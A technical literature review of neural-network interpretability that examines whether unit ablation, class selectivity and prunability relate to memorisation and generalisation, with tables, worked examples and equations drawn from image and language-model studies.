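| Normalised margins | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Across all networks, prunability correctly ranks about 82% of pairs by generalisation, mostly because the networks differ in dropout rate. Dropout trains a network to work with parts missing, so it would raise tolerance of unit removal whatever its effect on generalisation. The overall result therefore supports the earlier finding less than it seems to. Among networks that differ only in weight decay or data augmentation, prunability barely predicts generalisation.

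Kuhn and colleagues also measured how much information prunability gives about the generalisation gap once the training settings are known. The score was 0.03, compared with 0.18 for margins, and they conclude that a direct causal link between prunability and generalisation is somewhat less likely. This shows that a high pooled correlation can come mostly from one setting, but it doesn't refute the correlation of 0.914, because their networks did not vary in learning rate. A stricter test of the ablation measure would fix the learning rate and batch size, change only the starting weights and data order, and check whether the area still predicts test accuracy.

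Experiments on pruning during training give another reason not to treat tolerance of unit removal as the cause of generalisation. In *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019), pruning that caused a larger immediate drop in accuracy often led to better generalisation in the end. Morcos and colleagues removed units only after training, so the two results do not conflict. A network that continues to train can recover from the damage and may benefit from it, as it can from dropout.

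### The description-length argument

None of this weakens the comparison of corrupted with true labels, where Morcos and colleagues manipulated memorisation directly. They offer an explanation for that effect based on description length, the number of bits needed to write down a solution.

Random labels can't be compressed, so a network that memorises a random labelling of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with ten equally common labels, must store about $50{,}000 \times \log_2 10 \approx 166{,}000$ bits. True labels depend on what the pictures show, so a network can store general rules instead. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) applies the same idea to arithmetic in an appendix, where the complexity of memorising grows with the training set and the complexity of the rule stays constant. Morcos and colleagues infer that a memorising network uses more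 of its capacity, and therefore more directions, so a random disturbance is more likely to affect a direction the network uses.

They add in a footnote that this assumes the memorising network uses a non-negligible fraction of its capacity. That assumption may not hold. The filters of the CIFAR-10 network contain about 7.8 million weights, so 166,000 bits is roughly 0.02 bits per weight. A network that stored random labels efficiently could leave most of its capacity unused.

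Attri and Guth provide some support for the claim that memorising requires more capacity. They trained networks of eight different widths on between one sixteenth and all of the CIFAR-10 training set. Networks across a broad range of widths fitted the true labels, but the width needed to fit random labels grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images. Since the number of weights in a convolutional network grows roughly with the square of its width, this is not far from a fixed number of weights per image. But these results concern the narrowest network that can fit the labels. They don't show how much of a wide network a solution occupies, which the argument depends on.

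Attri and Guth also found that networks do not learn random labels independently of one another. The more images there were in the training set, the fewer times a network had to see each one to memorise its label. In some conditions this was true even when the images were random pixels. The labels still take the same number of bits to store, but the finding is evidence against thinking of a memorising network as a table with a separate entry for each image.

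Grokking provides more direct evidence about how much of a network is in use. In grokking, a network first fits its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, generalises. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on a parity task. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, all 1 or −1, and the answer was the product of three of them, whose positions the network had to learn from 1,000 examples. At regular points in training, they removed the units with the smallest incoming weights and counted how many units they had to keep to preserve all the network's answers. The count was large while the network only fitted its examples and fell by orders of magnitude when the network began to generalise. In five runs, the final counts were 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8. The weights of those few units grew rapidly just before the change, while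 the other units' weights shrank.

This fits the premise that a generalising solution can use far fewer units. But Merrill and colleagues warn that the earlier, dense network is "not exactly memorizing". In a related experiment with addition, a network that had not yet generalised fully could solve a new sum if it had seen the same two numbers in the opposite order.

However, the parity result also reveals a gap in the argument. Suppose a network has 1,000 units and relies on 6 of them, all of which it needs. Removing one unit at random would almost certainly do no harm, as the argument implies. But the chance that all six remain is about 53% after removing 10% of the units, 18% after 25%, and under 2% after 50%. The cumulative ablation curve would drop early, even though the network generalises perfectly. The argument accounts for how often a removal hits a unit in use, but not for how much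 damage that does. A high ablation curve also requires redundancy, so that other units can compensate for those removed.

Some generalising networks evidently tolerate the loss of many units. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, trained a network with 256 hidden units to add numbers modulo 53, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 53. At several points in training, they tested the network with different shares of its units silenced at random. After 1,000 passes through the data, when the network had started to generalise, silencing even a small share lowered its test accuracy. After about 1,500 passes, when it generalised well, silencing up to 20% had little effect, and accuracy did not fall substantially until half the units were silenced. Morcos and colleagues found the same pattern, but they measured accuracy on training examples instead of new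 ones. This kind of test cannot measure robustness during the purely memorising stage, because test accuracy is already near zero before any units are removed.

*To grok or not to grok* (2023) reports that, in similar networks trained with 35% of the answers corrupted, removing a significant share of the units did not increase test error, as long as the units with the least periodic weights were removed first. Wider networks needed more units to keep generalising, but the number needed grew more slowly than the width.

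Margins offer an explanation that doesn't depend on capacity. Two networks can have the same training accuracy even if one classifies each image correctly by only a small margin. A small disturbance, such as a missing unit or noise, would then change more of that network's answers. Morcos and colleagues matched their networks on training accuracy but not on margins, and random labels take longer to learn. According to a curve that Attri and Guth fitted for one of their networks, reaching 95% training accuracy takes about 12 passes through all of CIFAR-10 with true labels and about 36 with random ones. Morcos and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 100 passes, which would have left a network with random labels less time to widen its margins. This explanation fits the noise results well, and margins were the best predictor in the comparison by Kuhn and colleagues. Ablating networks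 matched on both margins and accuracy would help to separate the two explanations.

### Where memorised labels are stored

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, asked how many units a network needs for a single image, whereas cumulative ablation treats the network as a whole. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 after giving 10% of the training images a wrong label. For a given image, they searched for the unit whose removal would most disrupt the network's answer for that image while preserving its answers for others. They set that unit to zero and repeated the search until the network's answer for the image changed. To keep the search from merely exploiting adversarial weaknesses, they averaged each answer over five noisy copies of the image.

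On average, changing the network's prediction required removing 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. More than 90% of the memorised images needed fewer than ten removals. Removing the units behind a memorised label also did less harm to accuracy on the rest of the training set.

A memorising network can use most of its units even if each image depends on only a few, because different images can depend on different units. If the average of 5.1 critical units per image also held in a CIFAR-10 network with 2,816 units and 50,000 random labels, each unit would be critical for about 90 images on average. Few units would then be safe to remove. The number of critical units per image may also be small more because margins are thin than because labels are stored in particular places. A mislabelled frog still looks like a frog, so a small change may be enough to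 push the network's answer back towards "frog".

The critical units were spread over many layers, and their distribution was similar for mislabelled and correctly labelled images. To test earlier claims that memorisation occurs in the last few layers, Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its starting weights and retrained it on only correctly labelled images, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last ones, the network again gave the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce them. Morcos and colleagues removed units only from the last three layers of their convolutional networks, so their curves cover only some of the layers that may store memorised labels.

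Maini and colleagues also found a way to choose where memorisation happens. In their "example-tied dropout", some units are always active during training. Each image has a small set of extra units, which are active only when the network trains on that image. After training, they remove all the extra units.

| Accuracy (Maini and colleagues) | Correctly labelled training images | Mislabelled training images | Test images |
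|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, before removal | 99.9% | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, after removal | 90.8% | 3.1% | 82.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers), before removal | 99.9% | 99.6% | 89.5% |
| SVHN, after removal | 95.8% | 1.4% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, before removal | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, after removal | 99.2% | 0.1% | 99.3% |

Most of the supposedly correctly labelled images that the networks no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original dataset. With ordinary dropout, a comparable CIFAR-10 network still fitted 99.5% of the mislabelled images. These results show that training can confine memorisation to chosen units, but they do not show that ordinary training does so. They also show that training accuracy can fall sharply while test accuracy rises. A steep ablation curve on training images can therefore reflect the loss of memorised labels rather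 than of what the network learned about images in general.

Memorising and generalising are much less cleanly separated in networks trained the ordinary way. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. When a network has learned this task, its weights rise and fall like waves. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit's weights, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. The discarded parts of the weights held most of the memorised errors. They also tried to divide the units into a generalising group and a memorising group, but this improved test accuracy much less. The same units were evidently involved in both generalising and memorising, so no choice of whole units could separate the two.

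*Reason to Rote* (2025) describes something similar in language models trained on arithmetic that included some wrong answers. One model had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, instead of 7564. The memorised answers were spread over many units and depended on the same computations the model used for correct sums.

Removing memorised text from language models runs into the same difficulty. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) located the units most responsible for repeated passages and removed them. This made the models worse at reproducing those passages, but also worse in general. The damage was greater when the passages resembled the rest of the training text, probably because the models used some of the same units for both.

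## Testing whether selective units are the ones a network depends on

The second experiment tests whether the most selective units within a single network are also the ones whose removal does the most harm. Removing units in random order shows how much damage a network can take, but not which units matter most.

### One unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues ran this experiment on networks with true labels:

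1. Record the trained network's loss on the test images.
2. Compute the class selectivity index of every unit.
3. Fix one unit at zero, measure the test loss again and restore the unit. The rise in loss is the damage.
4. Repeat for the other units.
5. Compute the rank correlation between selectivity and damage, first over the whole network and then within each layer.

The loss is more sensitive than accuracy to the removal of a single unit because it changes with even small shifts in the network's confidence, including when all the network's answers stay the same.

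If a network depended mainly on its selective units, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it would be strongly positive. In the MNIST network the correlation was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units did almost no damage. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing less selective units tended to do more damage. Selective units were no more important than others in the ImageNet network either. Mutual information gave similar results.

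Depth accounts for part of this. In all three networks, removing units from early layers did more damage than removing them from late ones, and early units have lower selectivity indices. When Morcos and colleagues computed the correlation within each layer of the CIFAR-10 network, they found nearly all of the negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones.

A unit in an early layer can be selective for a feature and still have a low class index. An edge detector has a low index because it responds to pictures of every class, but later layers may need its output for all of them. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) cites an experiment by Ukita on early-layer units that prefer edges of a particular orientation. Removing these units did more damage than removing early-layer units without such a preference.

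A later experiment, described in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), supports the basic finding. In a fully trained ResNet-50, removing the most selective feature maps first did less damage than removing feature maps at random.

### Damage to single classes

All these tests average the damage over every class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) also measured the damage to each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

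One unit in the Places version of AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

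Overall accuracy hides such losses because it averages over so many classes. If a network has 1,000 equally common classes and loses 50 points on one of them, its overall accuracy changes by

$$\frac{50}{1000} = 0.05 \text{ points}.$$

The change is 0.14 points with 365 classes but 5 points with ten, which would be hard to miss. Averaging over classes is therefore a good explanation for the small effects in ImageNet and Places networks, but a weaker one for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results.

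Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units tends to reduce overall accuracy less. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which class that would be from the unit's selectivity for each class. On units from two new copies of the network, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random.

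Reporting only the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage somewhat, because the largest of 365 noisy measurements will be large by chance. Places has 200 validation images per class, so each image counts for half a percentage point of that class's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of a layer's units and took the worst-hit class in the same way. Single units still did more damage to their worst-hit class than the mixtures did, which suggests that chance is not the whole explanation.

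Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing the first five lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. This shows that recognition of a class can depend heavily on a few units in a layer. Zhou and colleagues call these units the most informative for the class, but they chose them by their effect on accuracy, so the result doesn't show that these units are the most selective.

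Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found that some selective units help one class at the expense of others. They removed each of the 4,096 units in two fully connected layers of AlexNet and of VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier. They measured the loss on 5,000 images, the five from each class that the networks recognised best. The table shows the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss after its removal. Sparseness, a second measure of selectivity, is high for a unit that responds to few of the 5,000 images, whatever their classes.

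| Layer (Kanda and colleagues) | Class selectivity index | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fc6 | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| AlexNet, fc7 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| VGG-19, fc6 | −0.32 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19, fc7 | −0.10 | −0.13 |

Removing some selective units even lowered the overall loss. Kanda and colleagues examined 597 units in AlexNet's fc6 layer that had this effect and a selectivity index above the median. Removing one typically raised the loss on its preferred class and lowered it on the others. They chose these units because removing them lowered the overall loss, so the units are not typical of selective units.

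The sparseness column suggests a simple reason for the negative correlations. Fixing a unit at zero has no effect on images for which its response was already zero. The butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues described was silent for 83% of images, so removing it could affect at most 17% of them. Units that are silent for most images get a high class index, but removing them can change the average loss only through the remaining images. In fc6, sparseness predicted the damage better than the class index did, even though it doesn't use class labels.

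### Comparing units from different layers

Amjad and colleagues suggest that negative correlations could also arise from Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each of several groups reverses when the groups are combined. The table shows four invented units.

| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
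| D | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |

Within each layer, removing the more selective unit does more damage. But across all four units, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is −0.6, because units in the second layer are more selective and removing them does less damage.

Amjad and colleagues tested this on fully connected networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. They trained 35 to 50 copies of each network from different starting weights, ranked the units and removed them cumulatively in that order. One of their rankings used mutual information. Another used a new selectivity measure,

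$$\max_y \sum_t P(t \mid y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(t \mid y)}{P(t)},$$

where $t$ is the unit's output, reduced to "active" or "silent", and $y$ is a class. The sum measures how far a unit's behaviour on one class departs from its behaviour on all images, and the score is the value for the class with the largest departure. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is active for only one class scores 3.32 bits, and so does a unit that is silent for only one class. The original index gives these two units 1.00 and 0.06, so the two measures can rank the same units very differently.

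When Amjad and colleagues ranked units across the whole MNIST network, removing those with the least mutual information first did more damage than removing units at random. Most of those units were in the first layer, and the second layer could not work without them. When they ranked units within each layer instead, removing those with high mutual information or high selectivity generally did more damage than random removal, and removing those with low scores did less. Exceptions included the second layer of the Fashion-MNIST network, where removing the least selective units first did more damage than random removal.

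Amjad and colleagues conclude that Simpson's paradox resolves the apparent conflict with Morcos and colleagues. The paradox can explain a negative correlation over a whole network, but Morcos and colleagues also compared units within layers and found no positive relationship in the later ones. Batch normalisation may explain the remaining disagreement. The convolutional networks in the 2018 selectivity tests used it, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks that had it.

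### Redundancy and synergy

The result also depends on how many units are removed at once. Suppose two units respond only to cats, and either one is enough for the network to recognise cats. Removing just one does no harm, so both seem unimportant when units are tested one at a time, even though the network can't recognise cats once both are gone.

Amjad and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network. They had to remove about 250 of the layer's highest-ranked units before the network could no longer classify, although 100 of those units were enough for full performance. The third layer had much less redundancy. The network could not classify without that layer's roughly 70 active units, while removing all the others made almost no difference. Amjad and colleagues also cite an experiment by Meyes, Lu and others, in which removing two units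 together often did more damage than the two separate removals combined.

The opposite case is synergy, where units are informative only in combination. Suppose exactly one of two units is active when the image shows a cat, and either both or neither is active when it shows a dog. If the four combinations are equally common, each unit is active for half the cats and half the dogs. Its selectivity and its mutual information with the class are zero, yet the network needs both units. Synergy would therefore weaken the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it. Redundancy would too, because it makes highly selective units look unimportant when they are removed one at a time.

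A layer may also need both selective and unselective units. When Kanda and colleagues removed many units at once, accuracy was highest if the remaining units were a mixture of the two. This is a reason not to conclude from their single-unit results that a network would work better without its selective units.

### The size of a unit's response

The class selectivity index depends only on a ratio, so it doesn't measure how large a unit's responses are. The cat unit, with means of 2.0 and 0.5, has the same index as a unit with means of 0.02 and 0.005. Removing the weaker unit will hardly change the network's output unless later weights are large enough to compensate for its small responses.

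Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, separated selectivity from size in four ImageNet classifiers. For each class and layer, they divided the units into 16 equal groups according to two measures:

- selectivity, which here meant the difference between a unit's mean response to the class and its mean response to other classes
- magnitude, its mean response to all images.

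They then removed one group at a time and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes.

In all four networks, removing the group of units with the highest selectivity and magnitude did the most damage on average. Few other groups mattered in AlexNet and VGG16, but several did in the other two networks. The damage varied greatly between classes. Removing the most damaging group from one layer of AlexNet pushed "bookcase" down nearly 300 places, but "junco", a kind of bird, fell no more than 60 places for any layer.

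Hayne and colleagues argue that earlier studies found weak relationships because they ranked units by selectivity alone, which mixes strongly active units with weakly active ones. They also trained simple classifiers to identify a class from the activations of each group of units. The classifiers worked well on units that responded much less to the class than to other images, but removing those units did not make the network worse at recognizing the class. A group of units can therefore contain information about a class that the network does not need.

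### Selective units in language models

The best-known example from language is the "sentiment neuron", a unit that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Radford and others found it in 2017 in a network they had trained only to predict text. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, report that when Donnelly and Roegiest removed this unit, the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed. A unit can therefore be a good indicator of sentiment without being necessary for detecting it. Leavitt and Morcos also cite work by Dalvi and others, in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

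More recent tests usually remove groups of units and compare the damage with that from removing a control group. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines units that distinguish the senses of a word such as "match" or "light". In models of up to 345 million parameters, fixing about 50 of these units at their mean activations changed the models' predictions three to five times as much as doing the same to a control group. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1.

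The damage was also specific to the word sense whose units were removed. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. In GPT-2, removing the units for one sense of a word raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences that used that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences that used the other. The overall changes in prediction were very small, as one would expect from removing 50 units out of 3,000 to 20,000.

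*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern for units selective for text about particular cultures. Removing a culture's units mainly raised perplexity on text about that culture, while removing random units had a negligible effect. Both results resemble the class-specific damage in image classifiers.

Other results are less clear. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examines units selective for semantic roles, such as the agent who performs an action. Removing the agent units lowered the score on a role-labelling test by 0.2 to 1.2 points in three models and raised it by 5.8 points in the largest. Each result comes from a single training run, and the models scored below 8% even with all their units in place, so the results provide little evidence either way. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language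 Models* (2026) reports that later layers can sometimes recover from damage to earlier ones. When they do, removing units may have little effect on the final output even if the network normally uses them.

Large language models can depend heavily on a few units. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for such units by disturbing them and measuring the effect. In a model with 72 billion parameters and, by their count, over 1.1 billion neurons, disrupting a very small set raised perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude. Performance collapsed suddenly instead of declining gradually. Qin and colleagues chose these units for their effect on the model, not for their selectivity, so the result doesn't show that models depend on selective units in particular.

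Leavitt and Morcos point out that removing units from a trained network cannot show whether the network could have learned the task equally well without selective units, because it learned its weights with the removed units present. Testing this requires changing selectivity during training.

### Do memorising networks rely on selective units?

The correlations reported in the 2018 paper compare units within a network, not networks that generalise to different degrees. They therefore don't show that memorising networks rely on highly selective units, although that is a common summary of the paper. The abstract encourages this reading by suggesting that networks which generalise well reduce their dependence on individual units "by reducing their selectivity". Leavitt and Morcos later described the paper as showing that a network's generalisation is negatively correlated, or uncorrelated, with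 the selectivity of its units.

Morcos and colleagues made three separate comparisons:

| Comparison | Training labels | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with true and with corrupted labels | True or corrupted | Those with corrupted labels lose accuracy sooner as units go |
| Networks with and without batch normalisation | True | Those with it tolerate removal better and have less selective units |
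| Units within one network | True | Selective units are not in general more damaging to remove |

They did not compare the selectivity of memorising and generalising networks. The greater dependence on units described in the summary comes from comparing those two kinds of network, but the difference in selectivity comes from comparing networks with and without batch normalisation. Batch normalisation changes many things about a network, so this difference does not show that memorising and generalising networks differ in selectivity.

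To support the summary, researchers would have to measure selectivity in networks trained on random labels, then show that removing the selective units does more damage than removing others. No published study appears to have applied the class selectivity index to such networks.

A study of this kind would first have to decide what counts as a class. Suppose a network has memorised random labels for 50,000 images, and one unit in a late layer is active for exactly the 5,000 labelled "truck". The unit's selectivity index is 1 if its responses are grouped by assigned label, but close to 0 if they are grouped by what the pictures show, because those 5,000 images include roughly equal numbers of every real class. Morcos and colleagues computed their index from test images, which have only their true labels, so the same method would miss a unit that is perfectly selective for a memorised label.

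*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* provides some related evidence from two versions of a VGG16 network, which differed in the scale of their starting weights and in the number of random classes. Each version learned one set of random labels and then trained on fresh images, and the paper shows how many held-out images activated each unit. In one version, this number dropped sharply as soon as the second task began, especially in later layers, and the network learned that task more slowly. A unit that responds to fewer images will often have a higher class index, but those images need not share a class. The effect also depended on the training set-up, so it is not a general property of memorisation.

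*Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (2022) found that pairs of units had less mutual information as the share of shuffled labels increased, both in a network trained on MNIST and in DistilBERT, a small language model. If units are less redundant, fewer of them can compensate for one that is missing. This would help to explain why memorising networks tolerate removal poorly, whether or not their units are selective for classes.

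### Why average selectivity can mislead

Comparing networks by their average selectivity can also hide differences among their units. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied "Rosetta Neurons", units that behave similarly in separately trained models. To find these units, they ran the same inputs through two models, correlated the activations of every unit in one with those of every unit in the other, and kept a pair only if each unit was the other's closest match.

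They did this for language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. The number of recurring units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many recurring ones, so their share is about 40% of the smaller model's. Untrained networks showed no such trend.

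The recurring units became more selective in larger models. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how strongly a unit's output favoured a small set of words. In the Pythia models, this score rose with model size for recurring units but stayed near zero for other units. For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each unit and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. The share of units whose images were judged to do so rose with model size among recurring units and fell among the others.

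They explain the split with a model in which features compete for a limited number of units. The feature of rank $r$ has importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and $s_r$ measures how cleanly a single unit represents it. A network with $N$ units solves

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a feature cleaner helps less the cleaner it already is. The solution is

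$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0,$$

and zero for less important features, which remain mixed together. The cut-off $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, more slowly than the number of units. A larger network therefore represents more features cleanly, and makes those that were already clean cleaner still, but these features account for a shrinking share of its units. The explanation assumes that training allocates units in this optimal way. Dravid and colleagues leave open whether that follows from how networks actually learn.

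Average selectivity across all units can fall even as the recurring units become more selective. Suppose 10% of a small model's units recur and score 0.5 for selectivity, while the rest score 0.1. The average is 0.14. If 4% recur in a larger model and score 0.8, while the rest still score 0.1, the average falls to 0.128. This may help explain why Wang and colleagues found a decline in monosemanticity when they sampled random neurons from the Pythia models, since most of their sample would have come from the less selective majority.

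These measures are stand-ins for selectivity, and none of them is the class selectivity index. The main experiments did not remove any units, so they do not show whether models depend more on recurring units than on others.

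## Raising or lowering selectivity during training

Removing a unit from a finished network can make selectivity look more necessary than it is. Suppose removing a cat unit lowers accuracy on cats by 20 points. If training had kept that unit from becoming selective, several others might have learned to recognise cats jointly, with no loss of accuracy. The opposite error is also possible, because a unit that is harmless to remove from the finished network may have been useful earlier in training.

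Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity during training to find out whether networks need to learn selective units. They measured the effect on ordinary test accuracy before testing robustness to altered images.

### A selectivity term in the loss

They built the class selectivity index into the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. In it, $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. The second term is the selectivity regulariser. It contains the mean selectivity of the units, averaged first within each layer and then across the $L$ layers:

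$$\mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{U_l} \sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_{u},$$

where $U_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$. The output layer is left out because it has to be class-selective.

A negative $\alpha$ lowers selectivity and a positive one raises it. At $\alpha = -1$, for example, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the network's loss. Reducing the mean to 0.22 lowers that penalty by 0.13, so the total loss still falls if cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13.

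Leavitt and Morcos recomputed the index for every batch of training images. Batches had 4,096 images (about 20 per class) for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, and 256 images (about 26 per class) for CIFAR-10. They trained 20 networks from different random seeds for each value of $\alpha$.

### Lowering selectivity

On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18's test accuracy rose from 51.57% without the regulariser to 53.60% at $\alpha = -1.0$. Every value tested from −0.1 to −2.5 gave a significant improvement. The improvement was gone at −3.0, and beyond −3.5, where mean selectivity was about 0.10, accuracy fell increasingly far below its unregularised level. The two CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet20 and VGG16, did not improve, but they lost little accuracy until selectivity was close to zero.

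| Network (Leavitt and Morcos) | Mean selectivity without regulariser | Mean selectivity with regulariser | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | none detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
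| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 point |

The ResNet20 result is strong evidence that a network can classify CIFAR-10 images well with almost no class-selective units. A network with low average selectivity could still rely mostly on a few highly selective units, but with a mean of 0.01, at most 2% of the units in an average layer can score above 0.5.

The gain on Tiny ImageNet may mean that ordinary training makes units more selective than is good for the network, as Leavitt and Morcos suggest. But many penalties that restrict a network improve its accuracy on new images, so the gain might not depend on selectivity in particular.

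Selectivity seems to matter more in late layers. When Leavitt and Morcos regularised only the first three layers, lowering selectivity still improved ResNet18 and had little or no effect on ResNet20. Lowering it in only the last three layers improved ResNet18 by less than half a point, over a narrow range of $\alpha$, and made ResNet20 worse.

### Raising selectivity

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest value tested, $\alpha = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 5.0$, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. At a regulariser strength of 2.0, networks trained for lower selectivity were 6 points more accurate than those trained for higher selectivity.

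The regulariser may kill units, but that alone does not explain the fall in accuracy. ResNet20 had more dead units at higher values of $\alpha$, which would leave it with less capacity. Leavitt and Morcos therefore repeated the experiment with an activation function that passes on a fraction of each negative total instead of replacing it with zero. This eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still fell steeply.

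Another possibility is that units get a high index by responding to almost no images, which would make them less useful whatever their class preference. Leavitt and Morcos found some such units at extreme settings. But at $\alpha = 0.7$, where ResNet20 had already lost 5 points, most of its units still responded to more than 80% of the images.

Strong regularisation in either direction also slowed training. ResNet18 normally took about 35 passes through the data to reach 95% of its best accuracy, but up to 51 with $\alpha$ between −2 and 1, and often longer outside that range. Its training always stopped after 90 passes, so some of the accuracy loss at extreme settings may come from unfinished training, though this cannot explain the loss at $\alpha = 0.1$.

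Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. They add that they tested only convolutional networks on image classification.

### Did the selectivity move to combinations of units?

The regulariser acts on single units, so training could satisfy it without making the network's code any less selective. Suppose there are two classes and two units. The first has a mean activation of 1.1 for cats and 0.9 for dogs, and the second has 0.9 for cats and 1.1 for dogs. Each unit has an index of only

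$$\frac{1.1 - 0.9}{1.1 + 0.9} = 0.1.$$

But the first activation minus the second averages 0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, and the next layer can easily compute that difference. If the units respond identically to all images of a class, subtracting the lowest value from the difference gives 0.4 for cats and 0 for dogs, so a fixed combination of the two units is still selective, with an index of 1.

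Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. The first was canonical correlation analysis, which takes the activations of two networks on the same images and finds the mixtures of units in each that correlate best with each other. The resulting distance between the networks is zero if one set of activations is a rotation of the other, or any other reversible linear transformation of it. Networks trained from different seeds are never at zero distance, so they needed a baseline:

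1. Measure the distance between every pair of the 20 networks trained with the same negative $\alpha$. This gives 190 distances.
2. Measure the distance between each of those networks and each of the 20 trained without the regulariser. This gives 400 distances.
3. Compare the two sets. If the regulariser only moved selectivity into mixtures, they should be about the same.

In ResNet20, the distances to unregularised networks were significantly larger at every negative $\alpha$, and in ResNet18 they were significantly larger at every negative $\alpha$ except −0.1. The difference grew as the regulariser got stronger. So the regulariser changed the activations in ways that a linear transformation cannot undo. This does not show that the networks lost selectivity, since they could have moved it into mixtures and also changed in some other way.

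The second check looked for selective mixtures directly. Let $A$ be a table of activations with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Leavitt and Morcos searched for a matrix $W$ that makes the mixtures $AW$ as selective as possible:

$$\text{minimise } 1 - SI(AW) \quad \text{subject to} \quad W^\top W = I.$$

The condition keeps the mixtures perpendicular to one another, so the search can't return the same selective mixture many times. They found $W$ on one set of images and measured selectivity on another. The mixtures were always more selective than the units, as expected, since each unit is itself one of the available mixtures. But the mixtures also became less selective as the regulariser got stronger.

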